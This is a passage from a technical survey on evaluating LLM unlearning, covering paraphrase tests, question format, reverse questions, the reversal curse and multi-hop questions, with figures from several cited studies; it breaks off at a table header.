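Papers write these scores as J with a subscript, and the definitions need checking. In Singh and colleagues' paper, J_P is the worst case over the rewordings. J_ICR is the worst case over primed versions, which place a few retained questions and answers before each rewording. J_W is the worst case over both sets, and J_Avg is the mean that they use for retained facts. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, define all four in the same way, except that their judge model gives a grade between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. They state that Singh and colleagues define J_P as a mean, but the formula in the current text of Singh's paper takes the maximum.

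### What rewording brings back

Singh and colleagues built LPF (Less Prominent Facts, called LKF in earlier versions of their paper) for this kind of test. It has 100 forget questions, twenty on each of five historical topics: the *Challenger* disaster, the Salem witch trials, the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland, the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa and the Battle of Talas. A typical question is who was the first person executed in the Salem trials (Bridget Bishop). Another 500 questions cover related events that the model should still know about, such as the Apollo 11 mission and the eruption that buried Pompeii. The researchers used GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 to draft the forget questions, then checked every answer by hand against Wikipedia and other sources.

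Models learned these facts during their original training, but less well than facts about celebrities. On LPF, Llama-3.2-3B gave the tokens of the right answers an average log-probability of −1.78, or a typical probability of about 17% per token. For questions about four celebrities in RWKU, the average was −0.52, or about 59%.

The experiment compared one plain question per fact with the worst case over fifteen rewordings and their primed versions. Measured forget accuracy rose by 31% for the original Llama model. After unlearning, the largest rise was 43%, for RMU. On RWKU, with nine rewordings, accuracy rose by 17% for the original model and by 6% to 28% after unlearning.

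These figures are percentage points, although the paper writes them with a per cent sign. On the RWKU benchmark, GradDiff went from 0% to 22.1%, and the paper lists this as a rise of 22.1, which can't be a relative rise because the starting score was zero. The LPF figures use the same notation, so they are almost certainly percentage points too. The original model's worst-case score on LPF was 76%, which means it answered only about 45% of the plain questions.

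The table gives the scores for RWKU's question-and-answer set. The gradient ascent model is a milder version of the one that could no longer write coherent text. DPO (direct preference optimization) is the technique NPO is based on.

| Model | Plain question | Any of nine rewordings | Any rewording or primed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.1% | 74.0% | 78.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 40.5% | 61.1% | 68.7% |
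| GradDiff | 0% | 11.5% | 22.1% |
| DPO | 28.2% | 38.9% | 42.0% |
| NPO | 24.4% | 42.0% | 50.4% |

Rewording alone raised the original model's score by 13 points, even though that model had not been made to forget anything. Some of the rise after unlearning would therefore have happened anyway, so a rise doesn't by itself show that a method suppressed the answer to the plain question without removing the fact. A fairer measure is the forgetting rate, the fall in accuracy relative to the original model on the same test. Rewording lowers this rate from 0.60 to 0.43 for NPO, from 0.34 to 0.17 for gradient ascent, from 0.54 to 0.47 for DPO, and from 1.00, apparently complete forgetting, to 0.84 for GradDiff. All four methods still look worse on reworded questions, though by less than the raw rises suggest.

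The 43-point rise on LPF comes from a short training run, with five passes over the forget set in its original wording only. For RMU to rise that much, its worst-case score must have been at least 43%. After sixty passes over the same wording, it was 19%. Longer training had extended much of the forgetting to wordings not used in training, so the gap between plain and reworded questions depends on how long a developer trains as well as on the method.

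Yüce and colleagues give a different example from TOFU. They measured extraction strength, which is 1 if the model reproduces the whole reference answer from the question alone and lower if it needs the beginning of the answer first. One method, FUNDIAL, cut extraction strength on the forget set by 93%, from 0.706 to 0.047, but cut the worst-case score over rewordings and primed versions by only 41%. The two measures differ in strictness as well as wording, because extraction strength requires an exact match, and a model that gets every word right except the last scores zero. Whatever the cause of the gap, a tester who relied on exact answers to the original questions would have greatly overestimated the forgetting.

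### Changing the form of the question

Rewording a question usually doesn't change the task, since the model still reads a question and writes the answer. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, studied what happens when the task changes. They took facts about well-known people from the RWKU benchmark and measured the probability that a model gave to the right answer in each task format.

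Rejection tuning trains a model to answer questions with a refusal such as "I don't know". It cut the probability of the right answer by 58% on ordinary questions, which resemble its training data, but by 34% on fill-in-the-blank sentences and only 5% on multiple-choice questions. Gradient ascent, which trains on ordinary prose instead of questions, cut the probability by 49% on fill-in-the-blank sentences and by 20% on multiple-choice questions.

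Ye and colleagues call this form-dependent bias and see two causes. A model trained to refuse may learn to refuse only when the prompt looks like the training questions. A model trained to avoid certain words may learn only to avoid those words. For example, lowering the probability of "1947" in texts about the novelist Stephen King makes the model less likely to write his year of birth. If a multiple-choice question lists 1947 as option A, the model can still answer "A", because the training didn't make that letter less probable.

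The ORT benchmark tests for both causes. It covers 200 real people and uses ordinary questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences and multiple-choice questions. Other questions lead the model to spell the answer with different tokens. For example, a model can write the word "tokens" as one token or as "to", "k" and "ens", and it processes the two as different inputs. Training against the single token may leave the split version available.

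Guessing makes the multiple-choice figures harder to interpret. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 80% on a question with four choices. If it loses the fact completely, the probability should drop to about 25%, a cut of 69%. So even perfect removal would produce a smaller cut than on an open question, but guessing can't explain a cut of only 5%.

These results can be reconciled with those of Singh and colleagues, who gained almost nothing from fill-in-the-blank versions, because the two studies made different comparisons. Ye and colleagues compared one format with another, whereas Singh and colleagues added the blanks to a test whose fifteen rewordings and their primed versions had already revealed nearly everything the blanks could. Singh and colleagues also didn't include multiple choice among their extra forms, and that format had the largest gap in the other study.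 A tester who includes multiple choice should report it separately and compare it with the guessing rate, because a worst-case score over several such questions would consist largely of lucky guesses.

Ye and colleagues also propose an unlearning method intended to work in every question format. It edits the weights so that the model treats one concept as another. After the edit, a model that reads "Stephen King" responds as if it had read "Donald Trump", and it gets questions about King wrong whatever their format. Ye and colleagues report much better forgetting than with the usual methods. However, the edit changes how the model interprets the name and isn't designed to erase what the model learned about King. A question that uses his pen name, Richard Bachman, or describes the novels without naming their author might still bring out the old facts. A model could therefore pass every rewording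 that contains the name and still fall well short of conceptual removal.

### Facts learned in many wordings

The wording of the original training data matters too. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) taught models the same invented facts in different ways and then tried to remove some of the facts. One dataset has 862 facts about the lives and families of 100 fictitious people, and the other extends TOFU. The researchers trained each model on either one or three wordings of each fact, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father" and "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry".

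Wu and colleagues unlearned with gradient ascent and with task vectors. In the task-vector method, the researcher trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set, works out how its weights changed, and moves the original weights in the opposite direction. By varying the strength of each method, they traced how much of the knowledge it was meant to keep a model lost at each level of forgetting. They measured knowledge as the probability of correctly completing a description that the model had not seen in training or unlearning.

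Facts that a model had learned in three wordings were harder to unlearn than facts it had learned in one, in that the model lost more of the knowledge it should keep. Unlearning was easier when the model had learned the facts it should keep in three wordings and the facts it should forget in one. The overall result was better when both sets had three wordings than when both had one. This may be because varied wording helps a model store facts in a more orderly way, which makes it easier to change one without disturbing the others. Facts were also harder to unlearn if they had appeared in the same passage as facts the model should keep.

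These experiments concern facts that models learned in a short additional training run, and Wu and colleagues leave facts from the original training for future work. If the pattern holds there, the hardest facts to remove will be those that the training data states in many different wordings, while stating neighbouring facts in only a few. The fact that Paris is the capital of France is a good candidate. The facts in LPF may be easier to remove, since they are obscure and probably appear in fewer wordings. JensUn's worst-case scores fit this explanation. They were 0% on LPF, 6.1% on RWKU's questions about famous people and 16.3% on RWKU's fill-in-the-blank items. This is weak support, because the models and training texts also differed between the two benchmarks, but a developer shouldn't assume that a method that passes on LPF will work equally well on famous facts.

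### Right answers by chance

Every extra wording gives a model another chance to guess. If a model without the fact guesses correctly with probability p on each of n wordings, and the guesses are independent, the probability of at least one right answer is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 0.5% chance of guessing the answer to each wording, it has about a 7% chance of getting at least one of fifteen wordings right. Adding fifteen primed versions raises that to 14%. With ten yes-or-no wordings, the chance is 99.9%, so the worst-case score is useless for such questions.

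Real guesses are rarely independent. A model may give the same guess for every wording, and the probability of a chance hit then stays near 0.5%. Dependence can also raise the probability above the formula's value, but never above n × p, which is 7.5% for fifteen wordings. For small p, the formula therefore gives a value close to the highest possible probability.

A model is very unlikely to guess LPF answers as specific as Bridget Bishop or Perboewatan. A lucky guess is more likely when the question asks which international agreement influenced Iceland's 200-mile fishing limit. A model could give the answer, the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, from general knowledge of maritime law even if it had learned nothing about the Cod Wars.

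RMU's worst-case score on LPF was 12% in the main experiment. Guessing alone would produce that score if the model had an independent 0.43% chance of guessing correctly on each of the thirty versions of a question. The leaks may well be real, but to rule out chance the tester would have to test a reference model on the same thirty versions.

If no reference model exists, the tester can count how many wordings reveal each fact. With p at 0.5% and fifteen independent wordings, the probability of at least one chance hit on a fact is 7%, while the probability of two or more is 0.25%. Over 100 facts, requiring two hits would produce about one false alarm every four tests, compared with seven per test under the usual one-hit rule. The stricter rule misses facts that only one wording can bring out, so it makes sense to report the counts under both rules.

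If none of fifteen rewordings reveals the fact, the same calculation as for repeated samples shows, with 95% confidence, only that at most 18% of all wordings would reveal it. This assumes that the fifteen are a random sample of the wordings people might use. Rewordings that three small models wrote under identical instructions are probably more alike than a random sample would be, in which case the result supports an even weaker conclusion.

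### Training on rewordings

A developer who expects a paraphrase test can train on rewordings in advance. Suppose a model learns to answer "No idea" to six versions of the question about the first execution at Salem. It may then recognise and refuse a seventh, even though the training has not required it to lose the name Bridget Bishop. Testing only on wordings left out of training doesn't solve this problem, because the model has learned to recognise the question rather than specific wordings.

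Singh and colleagues compared JensUn with a variant that trains towards the same refusal but uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both trained on five rewordings of each question. On unseen rewordings and primed versions, JensUn scored 0% and the variant 1%. After further training on unrelated facts, the variant's score rose to 40%, while JensUn's reached only 3%. The unrelated facts could not have taught the variant the answers, so it must have still had many of them when it scored 1%.

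JensUn's refusals also spread to questions it should have answered. Refusals and broken replies made up 0.5% of its answers about other space missions but 9.0% of its answers on topics close to the Cod Wars. This difference is consistent with the model having partly learned to refuse based on a question's subject.

Developers may not need rewordings to get this effect. Singh and colleagues trained for ten passes over data that included five rewordings of each question, and separately for sixty passes over the original questions alone, which takes about the same amount of training. The worst-case score for JensUn was 0% in both cases. For NPO it was 6% with rewordings and 3% without, and for RMU it was 12% with and 19% without. A tester therefore can't tell from the training data alone how far a refusal will extend.

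### What rewordings leave out

Fifteen rewordings of a question about the first execution at Salem test only whether a model can still give one name, not whether it still knows the rest of what it learned from the same source. For some purposes, the rest matters more. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Erasure Illusion* that a publisher who wants a novel removed, or a safety team that wants to remove dangerous knowledge, also cares about what the model can derive from the text. They ask whether the usual measures of unlearning would detect this derived knowledge if it survived.

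In their opening example, they trained a Llama model on twelve fantasy novels and fan fiction about them, then used NPO to unlearn one novel published after the model's original training. They scored sentences from that novel's fan fiction with Min-K%, which uses a sentence's least probable tokens to estimate whether it was in the training data. The further a sentence was from the novel in the model's internal representation, the less forgotten it appeared. This example is weaker than it looks because the model had trained directly on the fan fiction and nobody had tried to unlearn it, so Min-K% correctly detected traces of it.

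The main experiment avoids this problem by generating new sentences. Jia and colleagues train a copy of the model on the forget set and use it to write sentences and repeatedly rephrase them. As it does so, an automated search pushes the sentences away from the forget set in the model's internal representation. They keep a sentence only if training on the forget set made it more probable, it reads fluently, and it is far enough from the original text. The first condition is meant to ensure that the sentence contains something the model could learn from the forget set.

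They then compared 100 such sentences with sentences from the forget set. The experiment covered three models, two unlearning methods, seven measures and three forget sets: a novel, a collection of toxic comments and texts on hazardous biology. Most of the measures rely on the probability a model assigns to a sentence. Jia and colleagues called a measure inconsistent if its average for the derived sentences differed from its average for the forget set by more than half a standard deviation. This happened in 77 of 126 cases (61.1%).

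The pattern is clearest for the novel, where 38 of 42 results were inconsistent, and in all 38 the derived sentences looked less forgotten than the forget set. For hazardous biology, 22 of 42 results were inconsistent, and for toxic comments, 17 of 42 were. In nine of the 39 inconsistent results for these two topics, the derived sentences looked more forgotten than the forget set, so not every inconsistency is a sign of hidden knowledge.

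Jia and colleagues selected sentences for their distance from the forget set, and the gaps grew when they required a greater distance, so the 61.1% also doesn't estimate the result for ordinary related text. Training on a novel may also make a sentence more probable because it shares the novel's style, even if it contains nothing from the plot. In one check, 90% of the derived sentences for the novel fell into topic groups dominated by sentences from that novel rather than from the eleven others. This makes style alone a less likely explanation, though shared vocabulary could still contribute.

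Jia and colleagues caution that a small gap doesn't show that a measure is sound, although a large one shows that it is unreliable for derived knowledge. They didn't ask reworded questions, so their results don't prove that a model that passes a paraphrase test would fail on related content. The results do show that a good score on the forget set can't replace a test of that content.

Whether a tester needs such a test depends on what the developer promised to remove. Jia and colleagues exclude cases where the aim is to delete exact data, such as a person's identifying details. If someone asks a company to delete a home address, rewordings of "Where does this person live?" cover most of the direct ways to ask for it, and the tester doesn't need to check what the model knows about the street or the town. If the promise covers a whole novel, rewordings of 100 questions test only those 100 facts,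 so the tester also needs questions about characters, events and consequences that the forget set never states explicitly.

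## Asking the question in reverse

A reworded question still names the subject and asks for the answer, which unlearning trains a model not to give. A reverse question gives the answer and asks for the subject. Peleg and colleagues pair "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?" with "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?" The second question is meant to test whether the model has lost the fact or only avoids it when a question names the subject.

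The two questions depend on different probabilities. Unlearning with the first question lowers the probability of "73" after a text about the Challenger. The training objective doesn't require the probability of "Challenger" after a text about 73 seconds to change, though it may, because both probabilities depend on the same weights. In one experiment by Peleg and colleagues, a model unlearned with NPO revealed 16% of its target facts when asked directly and 92% when asked in reverse.

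The reverse direction depends on the questions used in unlearning. *Cascade* (2026) illustrates direct recall with a TOFU question that asks for the full name of an author who was born in Taipei on a certain date and writes about leadership. Since that question gives a description and asks for a name, the reverse question would give the name and ask for the birthplace or birth date.

### The reversal curse

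Language models often fail reverse questions even when nobody has tried to remove a fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this problem in *The Reversal Curse*. They had GPT-4 invent celebrities with unique descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". They trained GPT-3 on 30 facts that always put the name first and 30 that always put the description first, with 30 paraphrases of each. They also included other facts in both orders to help the model learn that such statements can be reversed.

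When the question followed the trained order, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for 96.7% of the description-first facts and the right description for 50.0% of the name-first facts. When the question reversed that order, it scored 0.1% and 0%, respectively. For the name-first facts, Berglund and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the right name and a random name after the description, and found no detectable difference.

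A second experiment used real people. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts was enough. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name him as her son. This evidence is less direct, because the experimenters didn't know how often the training data stated each fact in each order. The models could reverse a fact when the prompt contained it, so the difficulty was in retrieving it from the weights.

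The usual explanation is that next-token training works in one direction. The sentence "The capital of France is Paris" trains a model to predict "Paris" from the words before it, but not to predict "France" from "Paris". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reviews an earlier proof for a simplified one-layer model. In that model, training on one order brings the forward probability close to one, while the reverse probability never exceeds that of a random guess.

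### Recall and recognition

Newer models do much better on reverse questions. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether each model had stored a fact by showing it the original text up to the missing detail and asking it to supply the rest. Without thinking first, GPT-5 could answer 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse questions about the facts it had stored. All but one of the models did worse on reverse questions. Letting GPT-5 think first narrowed its gap from 9 points to 2.

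The gap disappeared when the models only had to pick the answer from four options. Reverse questions were then easier than direct ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

That doesn't quite follow. One of their facts is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If a question asks which band played its first gig there and lists Oasis as an option, a model can start from Oasis and check whether the club fits, so it may need only the forward link from the band to the club.

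A tester doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because a model that recognises the right subject more often than chance must still have some of the fact. A reverse question should therefore have a recall version and a recognition version. The recall version leaves the subject's name out of the prompt, so a refusal triggered by the name won't hide the fact. The recognition version includes the name, which could trigger a refusal, but the model doesn't have to retrieve the name unaided. If an unlearned model can't recall the subject but recognises it as often as the original model does, the tester should conclude that unlearning has made the fact harder to retrieve without removing it.

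### Two entries for one fact

Some training methods largely cure the reversal curse by hiding parts of a text and training the model to fill them in from the words on both sides. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines what these methods change inside a model. The researchers taught models most facts in both orders but kept some in the forward order only, then asked about those in reverse. On a set of fictional celebrities, models given ordinary next-token training scored near 0%. With hidden-word training, BERT, an older model that reads in both directions, scored 86.4%, and Gemma 3, a conventional chatbot model, scored 45.0%.

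The improvement depended on making the model predict the subject. When Coda-Forno and colleagues hid other parts of the text but never the subject, reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run this check.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activations for a fact with those for its reverse. If the models stored each fact once and read it in either direction, the two should be close together, but they were far apart. In Gemma, a simple classifier couldn't tell whether the step from a fact led to its own reverse or to an unrelated fact. The researchers infer that a model stores the two directions as separate entries. Their classifier could detect only linear relationships, so a more complicated link between the entries remains possible. The models had also learned these facts in special training runs, and facts from their original training may be stored differently.

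The analysis by Jeon and colleagues seems at first to point the other way. They study masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in gaps in any order and suffer less from the reversal curse. In their one-layer version, the support that a visible word B gives to the word A as the filler for a gap is:

α × Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) measures how strongly B points to A, regardless of where the two words appear. The attention weight α depends on their positions. Training a model to fill the gap in "[gap] is B" with A raises Y(A, B), and the model can use the same value to answer "B is [gap]", which is why these models handle reversed sentences better.

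The two sentences, however, share the step from B to A. The step from A to B uses a different value, Y(B, A). Suppose a developer trains a network to unlearn a fact with questions that contain A and ask for B. In this simplified model, that training changes Y(B, A) but not Y(A, B), so the network can still answer the reverse question. A large network won't separate the two values so neatly, but the example shows how unlearning could block one direction but not the other.

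### What a pass or a fail means

A model that answers a reverse question correctly may be using a separate entry for the reverse direction, which unlearning never reached. For example, it could have lost the entry that leads from Stephen King to his pen name, Richard Bachman, but kept the one that leads from Bachman to King. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the forward entry survives, but it still refutes conceptual removal if the model needed the target fact to answer.

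A developer can respond by also training on reverse questions. Peleg and colleagues did this for four topics, which they unlearned one after another. The original Llama model's answers to reverse questions revealed 91% of the facts, and five unlearning methods reduced this to between 0% and 29%. But after this training, a model may pass the reverse test because it has learned to suppress its answers, just as it can with rewordings. The tester then needs to check for the fact in a way the training didn't cover.

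Failing a reverse question is evidence of forgetting only if the original model answered it correctly. GPT-4 failed two thirds of the questions about celebrities' parents even though its knowledge was intact. The problem is worse for invented facts that a model has learned in only one order, because the original model may fail nearly all the reverse questions, so unlearning can hardly lower the score. Reverse tests work better for facts that the training data states in both orders, as it surely does for the capital of France.

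A tester who can read the model's output probabilities can also use Berglund and colleagues' comparison with random names. An unlearned model may never produce the right subject but still give it a higher probability than other subjects of the same kind. If the original model also gave it a higher probability, some of the association has probably survived.

### Results from two benchmarks

The clearest figures come from *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026), which uses a benchmark built on triples from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The researchers used only direct questions to make models unlearn facts, then tested each model with direct, reworded, reverse and multi-hop questions. They kept only questions the models could answer before unlearning.

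The table shows the average word overlap (ROUGE-L) between the models' replies and the right answers, so a lower figure means more forgetting. Dahal and colleagues report one minus this number. Their method, NEDS, combines NPO with ordinary training on neighbouring facts.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, direct | Llama 3 8B, reverse | Mistral 7B, direct | Mistral 7B, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.926 | 0.904 | 0.747 | 0.636 |
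| Gradient ascent | 0.765 | 0.764 | 0.015 | 0.678 |
| NPO | 0.365 | 0.791 | 0.008 | 0.270 |
| NEDS | 0 | 0.275 | 0 | 0.438 |

The most striking case is Mistral after gradient ascent, which seems to have forgotten almost everything when asked direct questions, but whose overlap on reverse questions is slightly higher than before unlearning. NPO on Llama caused a large drop on direct questions and a small one on reverse questions. Gradient ascent on Llama had little effect on either kind of question.

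The results for NEDS on Mistral show most clearly why a test should include reverse questions. The model's replies had no overlap with the right answers to direct or reworded questions and almost none on multi-hop questions, but they kept about 69% of the original overlap on reverse questions. NEDS left less overlap on reverse questions than the other methods in the table on Llama, but NPO left less than NEDS on Mistral. Dahal and colleagues' description of NEDS as better than the other methods at erasing reverse links therefore fits the Llama results but not the Mistral ones.

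ROUGE-L is imprecise here too. The original Mistral model scored only 0.636 on reverse questions it had supposedly answered correctly. But imprecision is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 0.015 and 0.678.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) included reverse questions among the nine types of adversarial prompt in *RWKU*. They found them to be one of the four most effective types at bringing out supposedly forgotten knowledge, along with multiple choice, commands placed before the question, and phrases such as "Sure, here is the answer" placed after it. Across all nine types, a model unlearned by gradient ascent had an average overlap of 46.7%, compared with 31.6% on plain questions. The two figures were almost equal before unlearning.

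The result for reverse questions is hard to rely on, because at least one of the questions is faulty. Jin and colleagues define a reverse question as one whose answer is the person the model should forget. Yet one of their printed examples for Stephen King asks who wrote *Lord of the Flies*, "an early influence on Stephen King". The answer is William Golding, and a model that had never heard of King could give it. Peleg and colleagues object more generally that RWKU's reverse questions don't test specific facts. The benchmark's direct question about King's pen name would make a good reverse question if reworded as "Which novelist has published as Richard Bachman?"

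### Reverse questions that don't need the fact

The question about the space shuttle has a similar weakness. Only two shuttles broke apart in flight, Challenger after liftoff and Columbia on its way back to Earth. A model can therefore answer "Challenger" from the words "broke apart" and "after liftoff" without knowing the figure of 73 seconds.

The scores of the original models suggest that this happens often. Averaged over the four topics, Llama revealed 91% of the facts when asked reverse questions, but only 74% when asked direct and indirect questions combined. A Ministral model revealed 85% and 60%. This is the opposite of what the reversal curse would suggest. Part of the reason may be that a famous name is easier to produce than an exact number. The reverse questions on a topic also tend to have the same answer, since each gives a detail and asks which topic it belongs to. A model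 that answers "Challenger" to any question about a shuttle accident could get many of them right, and the tester would count one surviving association as many surviving facts.

The answer "Challenger" reveals nothing if the developer promised to remove only the number of seconds. If the promise covered the whole disaster, the answer is a leak because it shows that the model still contains the fact that the Challenger broke apart after liftoff, though the question was written to test a different fact.

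A tester can check whether a question like "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?" depends on its crucial detail by asking it again without the detail, or with a false one, such as 40 seconds. If the original model still answers "Challenger", the question doesn't test whether it knows the 73 seconds. A question is worth keeping only if the original model answers it correctly with the right detail and fails without it.

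Other reverse questions have too many right answers. King was born in Portland, Maine, but so were many other people, and correctly naming one of them doesn't show whether the model has lost the fact about King. Dahal and colleagues avoided this problem by running their strict reverse tests on relations that mostly have a single answer, such as "capital of", and leaving out common-sense relations such as "used for", where many objects fit the same description. Calderon and colleagues used a language model with web search to find ambiguous questions, and dropped a fact if any of its questions failed. Fewer than half of their 5,000 candidate facts passed all the checks.

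Adding details to the question makes the answer unique but brings back the shuttle problem. "Which horror novelist, born in Portland, Maine, wrote *Carrie*?" has one right answer, but a model can give it from the title alone. The best facts for a reverse recall test identify their subject on their own, as a pen name or a capital city does. For a birthplace, a recognition version is safer because the answer has to be unique only among the people listed. The question can ask which of four horror novelists was born in Portland, Maine, as long as the other three were born elsewhere and nothing else in the question points to Stephen King.

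## Questions that use the forgotten fact as a step

A multi-hop question combines the forgotten fact with another, while a reverse question asks about only one fact. A model may therefore need the forgotten fact to find an answer that never mentions it. The answer to "Which river runs through the capital of France?" is the Seine, and the natural way to find it is to recall Paris first. Training a model to fail "What is the capital of France?" doesn't directly make "the Seine" less likely.

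### Building a question from a chain of facts

A tester needs two triples in which the object of one is the subject of the other. *Breaking Chains* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses (Tesla, chief executive officer, Elon Musk) and (Elon Musk, place of birth, Pretoria). Musk is the linking entity, which many papers call the bridge entity. The tester takes the direct question "What is the birthplace of Elon Musk?" and replaces his name with a description from the Tesla triple, which gives "What is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO?" Each further triple adds a hop to the question.

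Testers often have a language model write the questions, but the model may name the linking entity or skip a step. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tell GPT-4o to leave out the linking entity. For example, one chain runs from Louis Joseph to France, his country of citizenship, and then to Europe, so the question should ask about the continent without mentioning France. Another model then splits the finished question into single-fact questions, and the researchers discard the original question if the single-fact questions don't match the original triples.

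The forgotten fact can be the final answer or an earlier step in the chain. The answer to "What is the capital of the country that first adopted the metric system?" is the forgotten item, Paris, while the river question uses Paris as a step. *The Unlearning Mirage* (Shah, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of question for a model that should forget Stephen King. The answer to "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" is King. Asking who is married to that author uses King as a step to the answer, his wife Tabitha.

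It makes sense to score the two kinds separately, because a method that makes the word "Paris" less likely in every context may block the metric-system question without affecting the river question. The right answers also provide different evidence. A model that replies "Paris" has produced the forgotten item, but one that replies "the Seine" may have found the river without using Paris.

People can also disagree about whether the model ought to fail the river question. Choi and colleagues point out that, because facts are so interconnected, nobody has settled how many hops unlearning should reach. Even a model that never learned the fact could name the Seine if it had another way to work out the answer. Multi-hop questions start from a fact and ask about its consequences. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) contrasts them with the opposite problem, in which someone deduces the forgotten fact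 from facts the model keeps.

### The 2024 study on MQuAKE

Choi and colleagues ran what they believed to be the first study of multi-hop unlearning. They used MQuAKE, a benchmark whose questions join two to four facts from Wikidata, and divided the facts into a forget set and a retain set. In the main experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B to forget 523 facts. They then asked it multi-hop questions that each depended on at least one of those facts, and usually only one.

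After NPO combined with training on the retain set, the model still gave the answer to 90.0% of the multi-hop questions, compared with 98.1% before. On direct questions, the figure fell from 99.2% to 66.8%. The unlearning therefore had a moderate effect on direct questions and hardly any on multi-hop ones. Because direct questions still elicited two thirds of the facts, the study doesn't show that multi-hop questions recover facts that had disappeared from direct answers.

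The percentages measure probing accuracy, which counts a fact as known if the right answer ranks first among the model's predictions. The model did much worse when it had to write the answer. The average word overlap between its written replies and the right multi-hop answers was only 29.2% before unlearning and 29.1% after.

The contrast was sharper in a smaller model, Phi-3.5-Mini, whose probing accuracy on direct questions fell from 89.1% to 36.6% while its accuracy on multi-hop questions rose from 81.4% to 88.5%. Choi and colleagues suspect that Phi had not fully learned this kind of material beforehand. If so, training on the retain set could have improved its multi-hop answers in general. Its accuracy also rose on multi-hop questions without a forgotten fact, which fits this explanation.

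Those other multi-hop questions are the most useful part of the design, because they show how much of a drop comes from general damage. The table gives the drops, in percentage points, for Llama after NPO with retain training.

| Facts in the forget set | Multi-hop questions with a forgotten fact | Other multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| 104 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| 523 | 8.1 | 2.9 |
| 1,046 | 18.5 | 14.2 |

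General damage to multi-hop answers accounts for nearly all of the apparent increase in multi-hop forgetting, which more than doubles with the largest forget set. This follows from the gap between the two columns, which stays at four to five points throughout. Without retain training, NPO brought accuracy down to 21.8% on the questions with a forgotten fact and 22.1% on the others, which means the model had collapsed.

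Choi and colleagues responded with a filter called MUNCH. GPT-4o splits each question into single-fact questions, and the original model answers them. The system refuses to reply if the unlearned model assigns a very low probability to any of those answers. With MUNCH, accuracy on the forget set's multi-hop questions dropped from 90.0% to 7.4%, while accuracy on the retained ones fell from 95.4% to 86.2%. A tester who saw only the 7.4% might conclude that the facts had been removed, although the system still contains the complete original model.

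### Twelve methods and up to three hops

Shah and colleagues built their questions from the model's own answers. They asked Llama-3.1-8B about each person it would have to forget, turned the replies into triples, and then asked about the new names that came up. The triples formed a network of facts, and the researchers used paths through it to write questions with one, two or three hops. They sampled 100 paths of each length and tested the model after applying each of twelve unlearning methods.

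Averaged over the methods, the unlearned models correctly answered 20.1% of one-hop questions, 27.0% of two-hop questions and 33.9% of three-hop questions. The original model scored 98.6%, 97.2% and 84.1%. Dividing by those scores, as for the forgetting rate, shows that the unlearned models kept about 20%, 28% and 40% of the original accuracy. The division matters most for three-hop questions, because the original model already got more of those wrong. The pattern was similar on two other models and on TOFU's invented authors.

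| Model and targets | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, real people (RWKU) | 20% | 28% | 40% |
| Phi-4-mini, real people (RWKU) | 25% | 33% | 48% |
| Granite-3.2-8B, real people (RWKU) | 20% | 28% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, invented authors (TOFU) | 22% | 31% | 43% |

When Llama was asked about real people, accuracy rose with each added hop for all twelve methods. It rose most for task vectors, from 28.3% on one-hop questions to 54.1% on three-hop questions. Using a less common name for the linking entity raised average accuracy on two-hop questions from 27.0% to 29.4%.

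This is less independent confirmation than it appears. Nine of the twelve methods are versions of gradient ascent, DPO and NPO, each used alone and with two kinds of protection for retained knowledge. Each run unlearned only two of the benchmark's 200 people, and the scores average three runs, so the results for real people rest on at most six targets per method. Shah and colleagues say they used only questions the original model could answer, but it scored 84.1% on the three-hop set, so the set must include some questions it couldn't answer reliably.

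### Six ways to use a fact

A chain is only one way to make a model use a fact indirectly. Qian and colleagues test six ways, mostly from formal logic. The table gives the plain name and logical name of each, with a question adapted to the capital of France.

| Structure | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chain (hypothetical syllogism) | Follow one fact to the next | Which river runs through the capital of France? |
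| Rule and case (modus ponens) | Apply a general rule to one case | Ambassadors work in the capital of their host country. In which city does an ambassador to France work? |
| False consequence (modus tollens) | Reject a claim because its consequence is false | Ambassadors work in the capital of their host country. This one works in Lyon. Could the host country be France? |
| Elimination (disjunctive syllogism) | Rule out alternatives | If the capital of France is neither Lyon nor Marseille, which city is it? |
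| Other name (Leibniz's law) | Carry a property over to another name for the same thing | What is the capital of the country nicknamed the Hexagon? |
| Shared property (conjunctive composition) | Find what two things have in common | What political role do Paris and Madrid share? |

They built questions of every type from MQuAKE and the Harry Potter books, then tested six unlearning methods on three models. The next table shows the forgetting rate, as a percentage, for four of the methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Attention shifting trains the model to attend less to important words in the forget texts.

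| Question | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vectors | Attention shifting |
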